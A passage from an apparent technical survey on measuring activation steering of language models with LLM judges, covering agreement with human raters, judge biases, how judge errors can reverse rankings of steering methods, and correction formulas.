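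Ratios can be even less stable. To measure how well steering carries over to other languages, Yang and colleagues divide the average gain in overall score on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts by the gain on English ones. If both true gains are 0.05, the true ratio is 1, but if each estimate can be off by 0.03, the estimated ratio could be anywhere from 0.25 to 4. Yang and colleagues avoid the worst cases by leaving out methods whose English gain is below 0.1.

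Even a correct interval covers only the variation that the evaluator resampled. AXBENCH's concepts are SAE feature labels, so resampling them shows how the result might change with other labels from the same source, but not with concepts that users would choose. This resampling also keeps the model, the layer and the training settings fixed. Wu and colleagues used ten concepts to choose the training settings for their steering vectors. They judged the settings by how well the vectors detected a concept in text, so those settings may not be the best for steering.

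The training texts are another fixed choice. A new set of 144 examples would produce a slightly different vector for every concept, and Yang and colleagues measure this variation separately by training on different subsets of the same size. Resampling also can't reveal a consistent error by the judge. If the judge gives a 1 to answers that deserve a 0, every resample repeats the mistake, and the interval can be narrow around the wrong value.

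## How far LLM judges agree with human raters on steered text

To check an LLM judge for consistent errors, researchers have people score a sample of steered answers under a similar rubric, then report how well the two sets of scores agree. They measure agreement with several statistics, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

### Raw agreement, correlation and weighted kappa

Raw agreement is the share of texts to which the judge and a person give the same score. It can be high even if the judge has no skill. If people give 85% of texts a 2 for fluency, a judge that gives every text a 2 reaches 85% agreement.

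Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, shows whether the texts that people score higher also get higher scores from the judge. Pearson's version uses the scores themselves, and Spearman's uses their ranks. A high correlation doesn't show that the judge's scores match people's scores. For example, a judge that always scored one point below a person would have a correlation of 1 but a raw agreement of 0.

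Weighted kappa shows how much closer the two sets of scores are than chance would make them:

κ = 1 − D / D_chance

Here D is the average absolute difference between the judge's score and the person's score on the same text. D_chance is the same average when each of the judge's scores is paired with the human score of a random text. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so the judge that gives every text a 2 gets 0. This is linearly weighted kappa, in which a two-point difference counts twice as much as a one-point difference.

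### What it means to match human agreement

AXBENCH checked its LLM judge against a small set of human ratings. Yang and colleagues, who rely on that check to justify using GPT-4o mini as a judge, report that five people each rated 30 texts produced by Gemma-2-9B under six methods. The correlation was 0.57 among the human raters and 0.58 between the judge and the human raters.

A sample of this size can show that the judge does better than chance, but not much more. If the five people rated the same 30 texts, a correlation of 0.58 with one of them has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.78. Using five raters makes the human scores less noisy, but each method still has only about five texts. If the judge had overrated one method and scored the other five fairly, Wu and colleagues would probably not have noticed.

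The near-identical correlations suggest that the judge is about as good as one human rater, which holds under simple assumptions. Suppose each person's score is a shared value plus an independent error. If two people's scores correlate at 0.57, each correlates with the shared value at √0.57, or about 0.75. The judge's scores correlate with it at 0.58/0.75, or about 0.77.

However, one person is not a very high standard. Under the same assumptions, the average of five people's scores would correlate with the shared value at about 0.93, because different people's errors partly cancel. A single judge has the same biases on every answer in an evaluation. The correlation of only 0.57 between people also suggests that the rubric leaves a lot open to interpretation, which a better judge wouldn't fix.

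When LLM judges agree with people as closely as people agree with each other, the result means more if people agree well. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three annotators and several LLM judges rated how unsafe a model's reasoning and final answers were, from 1 to 5. The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at 0.74 for the reasoning and 0.78 for the answers, and the judges' ratings correlated with the annotators' at 0.80 and 0.82. The study balanced its 80 samples across kinds of safety failure, so it is only indirect evidence about text that steering has damaged.

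### Why fluency has more exact agreement but a lower kappa

Macocco and colleagues ran a much larger check. The six authors divided 1,200 continuations among themselves and scored them without knowing which model or method had produced each one, though the counts for the three main scores add up to only 1,188. They used the same instructions as their judge, OLMo2-32B. They also rated 200 continuations from the toxicity test.

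| Score | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Raw agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 83.5% | 0.779 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 84.5% | 0.620 |
| Relevance | 817 | 326 | 45 | 68.8% | 0.456 |
| Absence of toxicity | 172 | 28 | 0 | 86.0% | 0.856 |

The judge matched the authors on 12 more texts for fluency than for concept, yet its kappa was clearly lower for fluency. Kappa compares the average difference between the judge's and the authors' scores with the difference expected if the scores were paired at random. The average difference was 0.17 points for fluency and 0.21 for concept. The kappas imply that random pairing would have given a difference of only 0.44 for fluency, compared with 0.96 for concept, because the fluency scores were bunched together. The judge's average difference was therefore 62% smaller than chance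 for fluency and 78% smaller for concept.

The small difference of 0.17 suggests that the fluency judge can estimate the average fluency of a large set of texts, but the kappa is a better guide to how well it identifies the less fluent texts within that set. The concept judge also made more of the worst errors. On 55 texts, one of the two raters, the judge or the author, found no trace of the concept while the other found it fully incorporated. Such a disagreement can make the difference between an overall score of 0 and one of 2.

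Relevance had the lowest agreement. In 176 cases, more than half of the one-point differences, the author gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Most of these answers elaborated on the instruction without carrying it out. For example, when asked to "Explain a belief", a model defined belief as a deep personal conviction instead of choosing a belief and explaining it. The judge's rubric assigns a 1 to such answers, so the judge failed to apply it.

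Macocco and colleagues say that agreement on relevance is close to agreement on the other scores after accounting for this mismatch. Counting all 176 cases as agreements would raise the kappa to about 0.69, if the difference expected by chance stayed the same. This correction is generous because not all 176 cases fit the pattern, and excusing disagreements after looking at them always raises agreement. The study's relevance scores came from the uncorrected judge, which had a kappa of 0.456.

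An overall score depends on all three ratings. If the judge's errors on the three were independent, it would have matched the authors on all three for about 49% of the texts. The true figure could be higher if the errors tend to fall on the same texts, but it can't exceed 68.8%, the rate at which the judge matched the authors on relevance.

The authors also rated a shared set of 30 further texts, and their average kappa with each other was 0.82. The judge came close to this for concept but not for fluency or relevance. But 0.82 is an average over all the measures, so it doesn't show whether the authors also agreed less on fluency. They had also designed the study together, and people who hadn't might agree less about how to apply the rubric.

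In AXBENCH, Wu and colleagues got better ratings when the judge wrote its explanation before the score, but Macocco and colleagues found more agreement with people when the score came first. Scoring first also cut the length of a judgement from about 150 tokens to 10. The two teams used different judges, which may explain the conflict. A check against human ratings therefore applies to a particular judge and prompt, and changing either calls for a new check.

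### Human ratings of abstract concepts

Xenos and colleagues tested a judge on AXBENCH concepts, which are often harder to recognise than concepts such as carrots or golf. They had 23 people rate 296 answers from an unsteered model and four steering methods, each at its best settings. The answers covered ten concepts, with six instructions for each. There were originally 300 answers, but four were left out because the judge returned no score for them.

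The raters saw each answer on three screens and couldn't go back:

1. On the first, they saw only the answer and rated its fluency.
2. On the second, they also saw the instruction and rated relevance.
3. On the third, they saw the answer with the target concept and rated how fully it appeared.

This order kept raters from lowering the fluency score because an answer was off topic or contained an odd concept. It resembles the AXBENCH setup, in which each judge receives only part of the information, except that human raters still remember the instruction when they rate the concept.

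No rater saw two answers to the same instruction or knew which method had produced an answer. Xenos and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed either of two test items. Raters had to give 0 for fluency to an answer that repeated a sentence three times, and 0 for concept to an unsteered answer without the concept.

They left out concepts about code and maths so that people could read the answers. They also left out punctuation and function words, where successful steering can look like damage.

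| Score | Exact agreement between raters | AC2 between raters | Spearman correlation, judge and raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 54.8% | 0.508 | 0.548 |
| Relevance | 67.4% | 0.796 | 0.548 |
| Fluency | 71.1% | 0.780 | 0.194 |

The figures for agreement between raters come from the 94 answers that more than one person rated. Gwet's AC2 and weighted kappa both correct for chance agreement, but they estimate it differently, so AC2 penalises a rater less when most texts deserve the same score. The AC2 of 0.780 for fluency is therefore not comparable with the kappa of 0.779 that Macocco and colleagues report for concept.

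In this study, people agreed least about the concept, whereas Macocco and colleagues found better agreement between judge and author on the concept than on fluency or relevance. The choice of concepts probably explains the difference. It is easier to tell whether a text is about carrots than whether it contains "terms associated with medical or scientific specifics", one of the ten concepts in this study, since a rater must decide whether a single technical word is enough. Good agreement on everyday concepts is therefore weak evidence that a judge can score SAE feature labels.

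The correlation between the judge's and the raters' fluency scores was very low. Of the 296 answers, the raters gave 228 the top score, while the judge gave 175 a score of 1, so they can have agreed on at most 64% of the answers. On average, the raters scored fluency 0.33 points higher than the judge did.

Xenos and colleagues attribute the low correlation to the judge's stricter standard and to the large share of human scores at the maximum of 2. This explains part of it, but probably not all. Suppose, for simplicity, that we count only whether an answer gets a 2. People gave a 2 to about 77% of the answers, and the judge gave one to at most 41%. If the judge were only stricter, and gave a 2 only to answers that people also gave a 2, the correlation would be about 0.45. The observed correlation was less than half that. Noise in the human scores must account for some of the remaining gap,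 since 202 of the answers had only one rater.

Xenos and colleagues also told the human raters to ignore lists and headings, and not to mark down a concept for being out of place in the answer. The judge's prompt used AXBENCH's original wording, which includes neither instruction. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, and an evaluator could remove it by adding both instructions to the judge's prompt.

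### Agreement on texts and agreement on rankings

The human scores and the judge's scores give the same ranking of all five methods, despite the disagreements on individual answers. Each method's average includes about 60 answers, so errors unrelated to the method tend to cancel. An evaluator who only wants to know which method is better can therefore use a judge that is unreliable on single texts.

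A judge that agrees closely with human raters on individual texts can still rank steering methods wrongly. Suppose every overall score is either 1.5 (success) or 0 (failure), and human raters find 40 successes in 100 answers from method A and 30 in 100 from method B. One judge makes random errors on 30% of each method's answers. On average, it still ranks A first, with 46 successes to 42. Another judge makes no errors on method A but counts 15 of method B's failures as successes. It agrees with the human raters more often, but it ranks B first, with 45 successes to 40.

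| | People | Judge with random errors | Judge lenient towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of method A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Average score of method B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Agreement with people on texts | – | 70% | 92.5% |

The judge with random errors still ranks method A first on average, although the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06 and takes more answers to detect. The lenient judge agrees with human raters far more often but gets the ranking wrong. To find this kind of bias, an evaluator has to compare the judge's scores with human scores separately for each method.

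The scores that Xenos and colleagues report suggest a difference of this kind. People and the judge both gave the projected vector an average overall score of 1.01, but one gave the runner-up, Linear-AcT, 0.50 and the other gave it 0.66. The projected vector therefore led by either 0.51 or 0.35, depending on who did the scoring. Both leads are large, and with about 60 answers per method, the difference between them may be due to chance.

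Reproducing the human ranking of five methods is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem. The unsteered model was likely to come last because it rarely expresses the concept, and the projected vector led by a wide margin. If any reasonable judge would place those two correctly, only the order of the other three tests the judge. A random guess would get that order right one time in six, compared with one time in 120 for all five methods.

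The study is also too small to reliably rank methods with similar scores. If each method's overall scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between two methods' average scores, with 60 answers each, has a 95% margin of error of about 0.25. In AXBENCH, the difference-in-means method beat SAE features by only 0.07. Confirming a gap of that size would take human ratings of roughly 700 answers per method.

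*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* also compares averages. Annotators labelled 240 items and could choose a steered or an unsteered response for each. On items about the target value, they chose the steered response 33% of the time with the proposed method and 15% with a plain contrast vector. The judge ranked the two methods in the same order, but two methods can be ordered only two ways, so the size of the gap is more informative than the match. On items about values that should have stayed the same, the rates were 14% and 12%, too close to separate the methods.

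*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares averages across steering strengths instead of methods. The study steered Qwen 3.5 9B, which played a chatbot's user, and measured whether its requests became shorter, more informal and less packed with information. Thirty people rated 200 requests at four strengths, with six ratings for each request. On a scale from 1 to 5, the human average rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at the highest strength, while the judge's rose from 1.63 to 3.39. The judge gave lower scores throughout this range but overstated the effect of steering, since its average rose by 1.76 points and the human average by 1.54. Subtracting the unsteered score removes most, but not all, of the difference in level.

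### Style, sentiment and labels for success

How well an LLM judge agrees with human raters depends on the quality being rated. In the role-vector study, the judge's correlation with the average human score was 0.798 for brevity but only 0.439 for informality. The human raters also agreed less with each other about informality, which is more subjective than brevity. Their Kendall's W, a measure of agreement, was 0.432 for informality, which with six raters corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.32 between any two of them.

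Zhou and colleagues also found that their LLM judge had difficulty with informality in their study of diffusion language models. Two annotators looked at 100 texts with the judge's labels and marked whether they agreed. They accepted 99% of the labels for sentiment, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. The formality errors were concentrated in the "informal" category, where agreement was only 55%.

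These percentages are probably higher than independent ratings would have given, because an annotator who sees a plausible label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one. The fluency result is harder to compare with other studies because the sample contained texts from all five levels of the judge's fluency scale. A typical sample has more fluent text, which makes raw agreement easier to reach. Zhou and colleagues treat fluency as a coarser signal than the other labels.

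Agreement is much better when the judge labels an injection as too weak, successful or too strong. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), GPT-5-nano gave each steered answer one of these labels, and three annotators checked 600 of them. The kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.83. The categories can be very different from each other. In the study's example, where the target is a response with emojis, an ordinary sentence is too weak, a sentence with a few emojis is successful, and a long string of emojis is too strong. Gao and colleagues used similar labels, which also largely matched a human annotator's.

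GPT-5-nano agreed less with GPT-5.5 (kappa of 0.74) than with human raters. Agreement between two LLM judges is therefore not a reliable substitute for a human check, even when one of them is a much stronger model.

*MetaSteer* (2026) reports another small check of GPT-4o mini, the AXBENCH judge. One postgraduate student, who spoke English as a second language, rated 50 outputs using the same prompt as the judge, half from AXBENCH and half from another steering study. The student's and the judge's ratings had an intraclass correlation of about 0.70, in a version that ignores any constant difference between the two raters. With 50 texts, the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.8. This overlaps with the interval for the AXBENCH check, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judge did better here. With only one human rater, the check also can't measure how much people would disagree with each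 other.

### Where human checks are weak or missing

Judge ratings are best supported for toxicity, everyday subjects such as carrots, and clear failures and successes of steering. People disagree so often about the abstract concepts in AXBENCH that a single concept score means little, although averages over many answers can still separate methods that are far apart. Fluency scores are useful for finding broken text, but a small difference between two methods may depend on where the judge draws the line between a 1 and a 2. Interpreting relevance scores takes the most care when many answers define or restate the task instead of doing it.

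Some studies use LLM judges in settings that these checks don't cover. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate answers to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, and found that steering usually harmed fluency more in these languages than in English. They relied on the AXBENCH check for this judge and did not add human ratings, so its fluency ratings in Korean, for example, have not been tested against those of human raters.

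Xenos and colleagues collected human ratings only for single answers and the three AXBENCH scores. They had no human ratings to compare with the judge's ratings of 20-turn conversations or its 0-to-100 scores for emotions and personality traits. For the emotion and trait scores, the judge gives the concept, fluency and relevance ratings in a single reply, so a check of three separate ratings doesn't apply to them.

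Human ratings support tests of concept removal only for toxicity. LLM judges also have not been checked against human raters on code, maths, punctuation or function words, because the one study that sampled from the AXBENCH concepts and described its exclusions left these out. Punctuation and function words can be counted without a judge. Running code would show whether it works, but people who can program would still have to judge whether it expresses the concept.

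## How judge errors can change a steering result

Random errors by an LLM judge mostly cancel in an average over many answers, but systematic errors, which lean in one direction, don't. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference with two terms from the social sciences. Random errors reduce reliability, which is whether a judge gives the same score when it rates the same text again. Systematic errors reduce validity, which is whether the score reflects what it is supposed to measure.

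A judge that gives a 2 to every text containing the word "wedding" and a 0 to every other text is perfectly reliable, but it isn't a valid judge of whether a text is about weddings. It would give a 2 to a text that only repeats the word a hundred times.

Researchers usually defend a judge by showing that its ratings correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this helps only if the human ratings are valid and measure the same thing as the judge's. They looked at three papers that compared LLM judges with the human fluency ratings in SummEval, a collection of rated summaries. The human raters had seen five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. The judges rated summaries singly or in pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and only one of the papers gave its judge the original definition of fluency. Even a high correlation would therefore not show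 that the judges and the human raters were both measuring fluency.

A more direct test of validity is to edit a text and see whether the verdict changes when it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, use two kinds of edit. One kind leaves the correct verdict unchanged, such as reformatting. The other changes it, even if the edit is only a word or two. They then measure two probabilities:

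S = P(the verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter)

R = P(the verdict changes after an edit that should matter)

A judge that gives every text the same score has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but the average of S and R is 0.5 for each, so an evaluator needs to see the two numbers separately.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. With the judges' thresholds set so that S was at least 0.90, S was 0.945 and R was only 0.319, meaning the judges missed about two thirds of these edits. R was 0.121 higher for edits that made a claim cover more cases than for edits that made it more confident, for example by removing a "may".

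None of this text was steered, but the same test would work on steered text. If an answer explains natural selection and mentions a picnic in one sentence, turning its paragraphs into a list should not change the concept score for picnics, and deleting the sentence should lower that score to 0. The weakness with confidence is a reason to run such a test before trusting a judge to score text steered with vectors for hedging or certainty.

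### How a judge can reverse a ranking

The lenient judge in the previous section erred only by passing some of method B's failures, which was enough to reverse the ranking. A more realistic judge also rejects some successes and passes some of A's failures. Suppose A and B have 1,000 answers each, where a success is a readable, relevant answer that expresses the concept. The true success rate is 60% for A and 50% for B. The judge passes 95% of each method's successes. It also passes 5% of A's failures and 30% of B's, because B tends to fail by repeating the concept's words.

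| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 600 | 500 |
| Successes that the judge passes | 570 | 475 |
| Failures that the judge passes | 20 | 150 |
| Success rate according to the judge | 59% | 62.5% |

B appears to lead by 3.5 points, although A is better by 10. Repeating the test on new prompts would give much the same result, so the error would look like a replicated finding.

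An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can undo the damage. Let p be the true success rate, c the catch rate and f the false-pass rate. The observed rate q counts the successes that the judge catches and the failures that it passes:

q = p·c + (1 − p)·f = f + p·(c − f)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (c − f)

For A, this is (0.59 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.60, and for B it is (0.625 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.50. If the judge passes failures as often as successes, c − f is zero and its verdicts contain no information about p.

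To estimate c and f, people have to label a random sample of each method's answers as successes or failures. The catch rate, c, is the share of human-labelled successes that the judge passed, and the false-pass rate, f, is the share of human-labelled failures that it passed. Each method needs its own rates, because pooling the labels puts both observed success rates through the same formula, which can't change their order as long as c is larger than f. In this example, the pooled false-pass rate is 170 out of 900, or 18.9%, which gives corrected success rates of 53% for A and 57% for B.

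The correction also takes more labels than one might expect. With 100 labels per method, the corrected gap of 10 points has a standard error of about 7 points. That is no better than ignoring the judge and comparing the success rates in the human labels alone. A different formula makes better use of a random sample:

p = q·a₁ + (1 − q)·a₀

Here a₁ is the share of judge-passed answers that people accept as successes, and a₀ is the share of judge-failed answers that they accept. For B, these are 76% and 6.7%, which again gives a success rate of 50%. The standard error of the gap falls to about 4.6 points.

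The first formula has its own advantage when the success rate changes, for instance when the evaluator tests the same method at another strength. The shares a₁ and a₀ depend on how common successes are, but c and f may stay the same. However, c and f won't carry over if a stronger injection causes a new kind of failure, such as repetition, where the weaker one only left the concept out.

The same correction works for scores of 0, 1 and 2, but it requires more rates. For each method and each rating, the evaluator has to know how often the judge gives a 0, 1 or 2 to answers that deserve a given score, which comes to six independent rates across the three scores. Mistakes between 0 and 1 matter most for the overall score.

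### What happens when the judge changes

Most evaluators don't know their judge's error rates, but they can switch to a different judge and check which results still hold. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (September 2026) describes such a test on steered text. The researchers steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct towards one of four values when answering climate questions: scientific accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. A judge compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and chose the one that put more emphasis on a named value. The net steering effect is the steered answer's win rate on the target value minus its average win rate on the other three, so a vector that makes the model more opinionated about everything scores about zero.

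The main method builds four "contrast" vectors from the differences between the model's hidden states with and without a persona prompt, then corrects for their overlap. Two judges, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o, rated nine methods on the same 50 questions. The table shows five of the nine, with their ranks in brackets.

| Method | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast vectors, corrected | +15.25% (1) | +15.42% (1) |
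| Principal-component vectors, corrected | +6.75% (2) | +7.92% (3) |
| Contrast vectors, uncorrected | +4.00% (joint 4) | +3.75% (7) |
| Probe vectors, corrected | +3.83% (6) | +5.58% (5) |
| Probe vectors, uncorrected | +1.50% (8) | +8.08% (2) |

The two judges, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, agree almost exactly on the main method and on the correction improving three of the four kinds of vector. But one judge ranks the uncorrected probe vectors eighth and the other ranks them second, and the correction helps probe vectors under DeepSeek but hurts them under GPT-4o. The judges' rank correlation is 0.51 across all nine methods and 0.30 without the top-ranked method. An evaluator using either judge would have picked the same best method, but a study of the other methods could have reached opposite conclusions depending on the judge.

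The small sample may explain some of the disagreement. On the full set of 200 questions, DeepSeek gave the uncorrected probe vectors +5.8%, so the +1.50% figure was imprecise.

The judges agreed much less on single comparisons than their averages for the main method suggest. They gave the same verdict (steered, unsteered or tie) on 59.2% of 7,200 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.393. They still disagreed on 27% of the comparisons in which both chose a winner, so ties don't explain all of the disagreement.

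The wording of the question had a similar effect. The researchers had DeepSeek compare 50 pairs of corrected and uncorrected answers and choose the one that emphasised the target value more. With the study's usual wording, it chose the corrected answer in 40% of pairs. When asked which answer "prioritizes" the value, it chose the corrected answer in 66%. A change of wording can therefore reverse a close result. The percentages don't show which method is better, because the sample included equal numbers of pairs that had earlier favoured each method, and the two methods were nearly tied on target emphasis anyway.

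The main finding held with two other models as judges. With GPT-5-mini, the correction added 7.4 points to the contrast vectors' net effect on 100 questions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it added 9.5 points on 200 questions, compared with 8.1 with DeepSeek, even though the Llama and DeepSeek judgments matched on only 55.6% of comparisons.

*MetaSteer* compares three judges on AXBENCH's protocol, with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring the same answers from Gemma-2-2B. Pooled across methods, their agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Within single methods, agreement was highest for LoRA (0.83) and lowest for DPO (0.33), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It was 0.71 for the difference in means and 0.65 for prompting. The pooled figure is higher than six of the seven single-method figures,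 probably because it also reflects the judges' agreement about which methods work better.

One judge was consistently more lenient, notably towards DPO and prompting. Uneven leniency of this kind reversed the ranking of A and B, but here the methods' ranking stayed stable across judges. The figure for DPO may be low because its answers express concepts more subtly. Whatever the cause, a small lead for a DPO-trained method deserves more caution than the same lead for LoRA.

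A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily a better one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang compared two ways of upgrading a judge, using text unrelated to steering. They tested four Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four datasets with known verdicts.

On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 61.7% for the 4B model and 67.8% for the largest. On 894 pairs from a broader dataset, PandaLM, the smallest model scored 77.9% and the largest 76.9%. Of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges, only two showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests, both from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it. With two outside judges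 included, a different judge came first on each of the three datasets of paired answers, so a judge's accuracy on one kind of text is weak evidence of its accuracy on steered text.

### Biases that matter for steered text

A judge asked to look for a named concept, as in AXBENCH, may find it in text that barely contains it, especially when the description is as broad as "terms associated with medical or scientific specifics". None of the studies discussed here isolates this effect on steered text. An evaluator could measure it by asking the judge to score the same answers for named concepts that nobody injected. If the judge often gives these a 1, a score of 1 for the injected concept is weak evidence that the text contains it. Comparing steered and unsteered answers in pairs reduces the problem, because the judge looks for the same named concept in both.

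An LLM judge's score for one quality can be affected by another. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence from text other than steered output that LLM judges confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and often follow their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. Wu and colleagues saw something similar on steered text before they gave each criterion its own judge call, but they published no figures. Separate calls can't prevent an answer's content from affecting its fluency score, because the fluency judge still has to read the content.

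In a possible example from *MetaSteer*, a model prompted to bring in scientific research findings answered a question about clothes drawers "through a lens of anthropological insights", in correct English. A human rater gave the answer 2 for fluency, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, gave it 1. The strange content may have lowered the judge's score, but one answer isn't enough to tell how often this happens. If it is common, steering methods get lower fluency scores for producing the content the evaluator wanted.

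Yang, Hou and Yang tested whether judges prefer longer answers by padding answers with a fixed, harmless string. On LLMBar, the measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. In the climate study, which used steered text, the correlation between an answer's length and any of its scores was below 0.28, and the researchers concluded that length was not distorting their results. This is reassuring, but a correlation of 0.28 would still mean that length accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores, and an overall correlation doesn't show whether one method produces longer answers than another. AXBENCH limits answers to 128 tokens, so many are about equally long, which leaves less room for this bias.

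A judge comparing two answers may favour the first or the second regardless of content. In the July audit, swapping the answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts on LLMBar and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. These figures don't come from steered text. The climate study randomised the order and took the majority of three verdicts, while AXBENCH avoids the problem by rating each answer alone.

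### When the judge also wrote the training examples

In AXBENCH, GPT-4o mini both wrote the positive training examples and judged the steered answers. If it tends to express "enjoyable experiences" through sunsets and birdsong, a vector trained on its examples will steer answers toward those images, and the same model will then judge whether the answers express the concept. Another judge, or a person, might associate enjoyment with quite different things.

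This would favour methods that learn from the examples over SAE features, which come from unlabelled text. It could therefore explain part of AXBENCH's main result, that ReFT-r1 and the difference in means beat SAE features. It can't explain all of it, because the plain gradient-trained vector learned from the same positive examples and had the lowest score, 0.026. Using the examples to choose SAE features didn't raise their average score either; it fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Wu and colleagues didn't rescore the answers with a judge from another company, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

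Tuning a method on a judge's scores may fit it to the judge's errors, and held-out prompts don't prevent this if the same judge scores the outputs.

Later studies separate the roles to different degrees. *MetaSteer* still trains on AXBENCH's data, but two of the three judges it compares come from other companies. Xenos and colleagues moved most of their judging to a Qwen2.5 model, but one of the models they steered, Qwen3-8B, is from the same family. In the climate study, the main method's vectors came from Llama's own activations, so they did not depend on examples written by DeepSeek or GPT-4o.

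Chen and colleagues have the strictest arrangement, with one model family writing the edits, a second checking them and a third judging them, while people decide the correct direction of each edit. A steering study could similarly use one company's model to write the training examples and another's to judge the answers, and have people decide what counts as the concept. Even then, the two models may share tendencies learned from similar training data.

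### Remedies and their limits

Wu and colleagues name the exact version of their judge, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, but they requested it by the general name "gpt-4o-mini". A company can point such a name at a newer model, so anyone who repeats the evaluation later might use a different judge without noticing. Requesting the dated version avoids this until the company withdraws it. An open model that the evaluator runs locally stays available longer, and reading the verdict directly from its token probabilities, as the climate study did with Llama, also removes the randomness of sampling. These steps improve reliability but not validity, because a fixed judge repeats its systematic errors.

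Evaluators also need to specify the rest of the procedure, including how their program handles judge replies it can't read. Yang, Hou and Yang had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 percentage points. But their program had recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A without tracking how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the debate. In a steering evaluation, unreadable replies may be more common when the steered text is broken, in which case dropping those answers would inflate the scores of the methods that break text most often.

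**Using several judges.** Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps very little. The smallest Qwen3 judge got 46.3% of LLMBar right with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The errors of the Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated votes. If k votes have errors that correlate at ρ, they are worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At ρ = 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04. The MiniMax judges' errors correlated at about 0.7, which makes five votes worth 1.3.

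Judges from different families also shared more errors than their different origins might suggest. They are still worth using, but reporting their scores separately is more informative than merging them. A merged score would have placed the uncorrected probe vectors in the middle and hidden the judges' disagreement about them. If every judge gives the same ranking, the ranking isn't due to an error peculiar to one judge, but it could still reflect an error they share, such as a tendency to accept repeated concept words.

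**Test texts with known answers.** Before scoring anything, an evaluator can give the judge texts whose correct scores are obvious:

- an answer without the concept, which should get 0 for the concept
- the concept's name repeated for 128 tokens, which should get 0 for fluency
- an answer in which the concept's main word has another meaning, such as the roots of a tree for a concept about mathematical roots
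- a good answer with and without the sentence that contains the concept

Such tests can expose a bad judge or rubric within minutes. A judge that passes them may still miss real failures, because steering may produce subtler ones than the evaluator thought to test. The judge's error rates on these tests also shouldn't be used in the correction formula, which needs its error rates on each method's actual failures.

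A bad judge can also pass a test if surface features of the texts, such as length, predict the labels. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on such features alone and tried them on five public sets of labels for testing judges. The classifiers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. In another set, RewardBench, the designers made sure that the preferred answers were no longer than the rejected ones. This reversed the problem, and choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of pairs. In a steering test set, texts with the concept should therefore match those without it in length, format and author.

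**Labelling a subset by hand** is the only one of the four remedies that measures the judge's errors on the answers under study. The sample has to be random within each method and large enough to compare methods, which usually means hundreds of labels. Evaluators can save effort by labelling only answers from methods whose scores are close, since no plausible judge error would reverse a very large lead.

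The correction assumes the human labels are right, but people often disagree about abstract concepts. Careless labels make the judge look worse than it is. If people mislabel 10% of B's answers at random, the judge's apparent catch rate falls from 95% to 88.5% and its apparent false-pass rate rises from 30% to 36.5%. B's corrected success rate stays at 50%, because B has equal numbers of successes and failures and the mistakes cancel. For A, the same error rate lowers the corrected rate from 60% to 58%. Random mistakes of this size would shrink the gap between the methods without reversing it. But if the labellers, like the judge, accept repeated concept words as success, the correction will leave the wrong ranking in place. A rubric with clear rules for scoring repetition is the best protection against that.

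## Which methods steer best, and at what cost to other abilities

In AXBENCH, prompting beat every steering vector by more than plausible judge errors could explain. Wu and colleagues compared the methods at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. The table shows average overall scores for five methods, out of a maximum of 2.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
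|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
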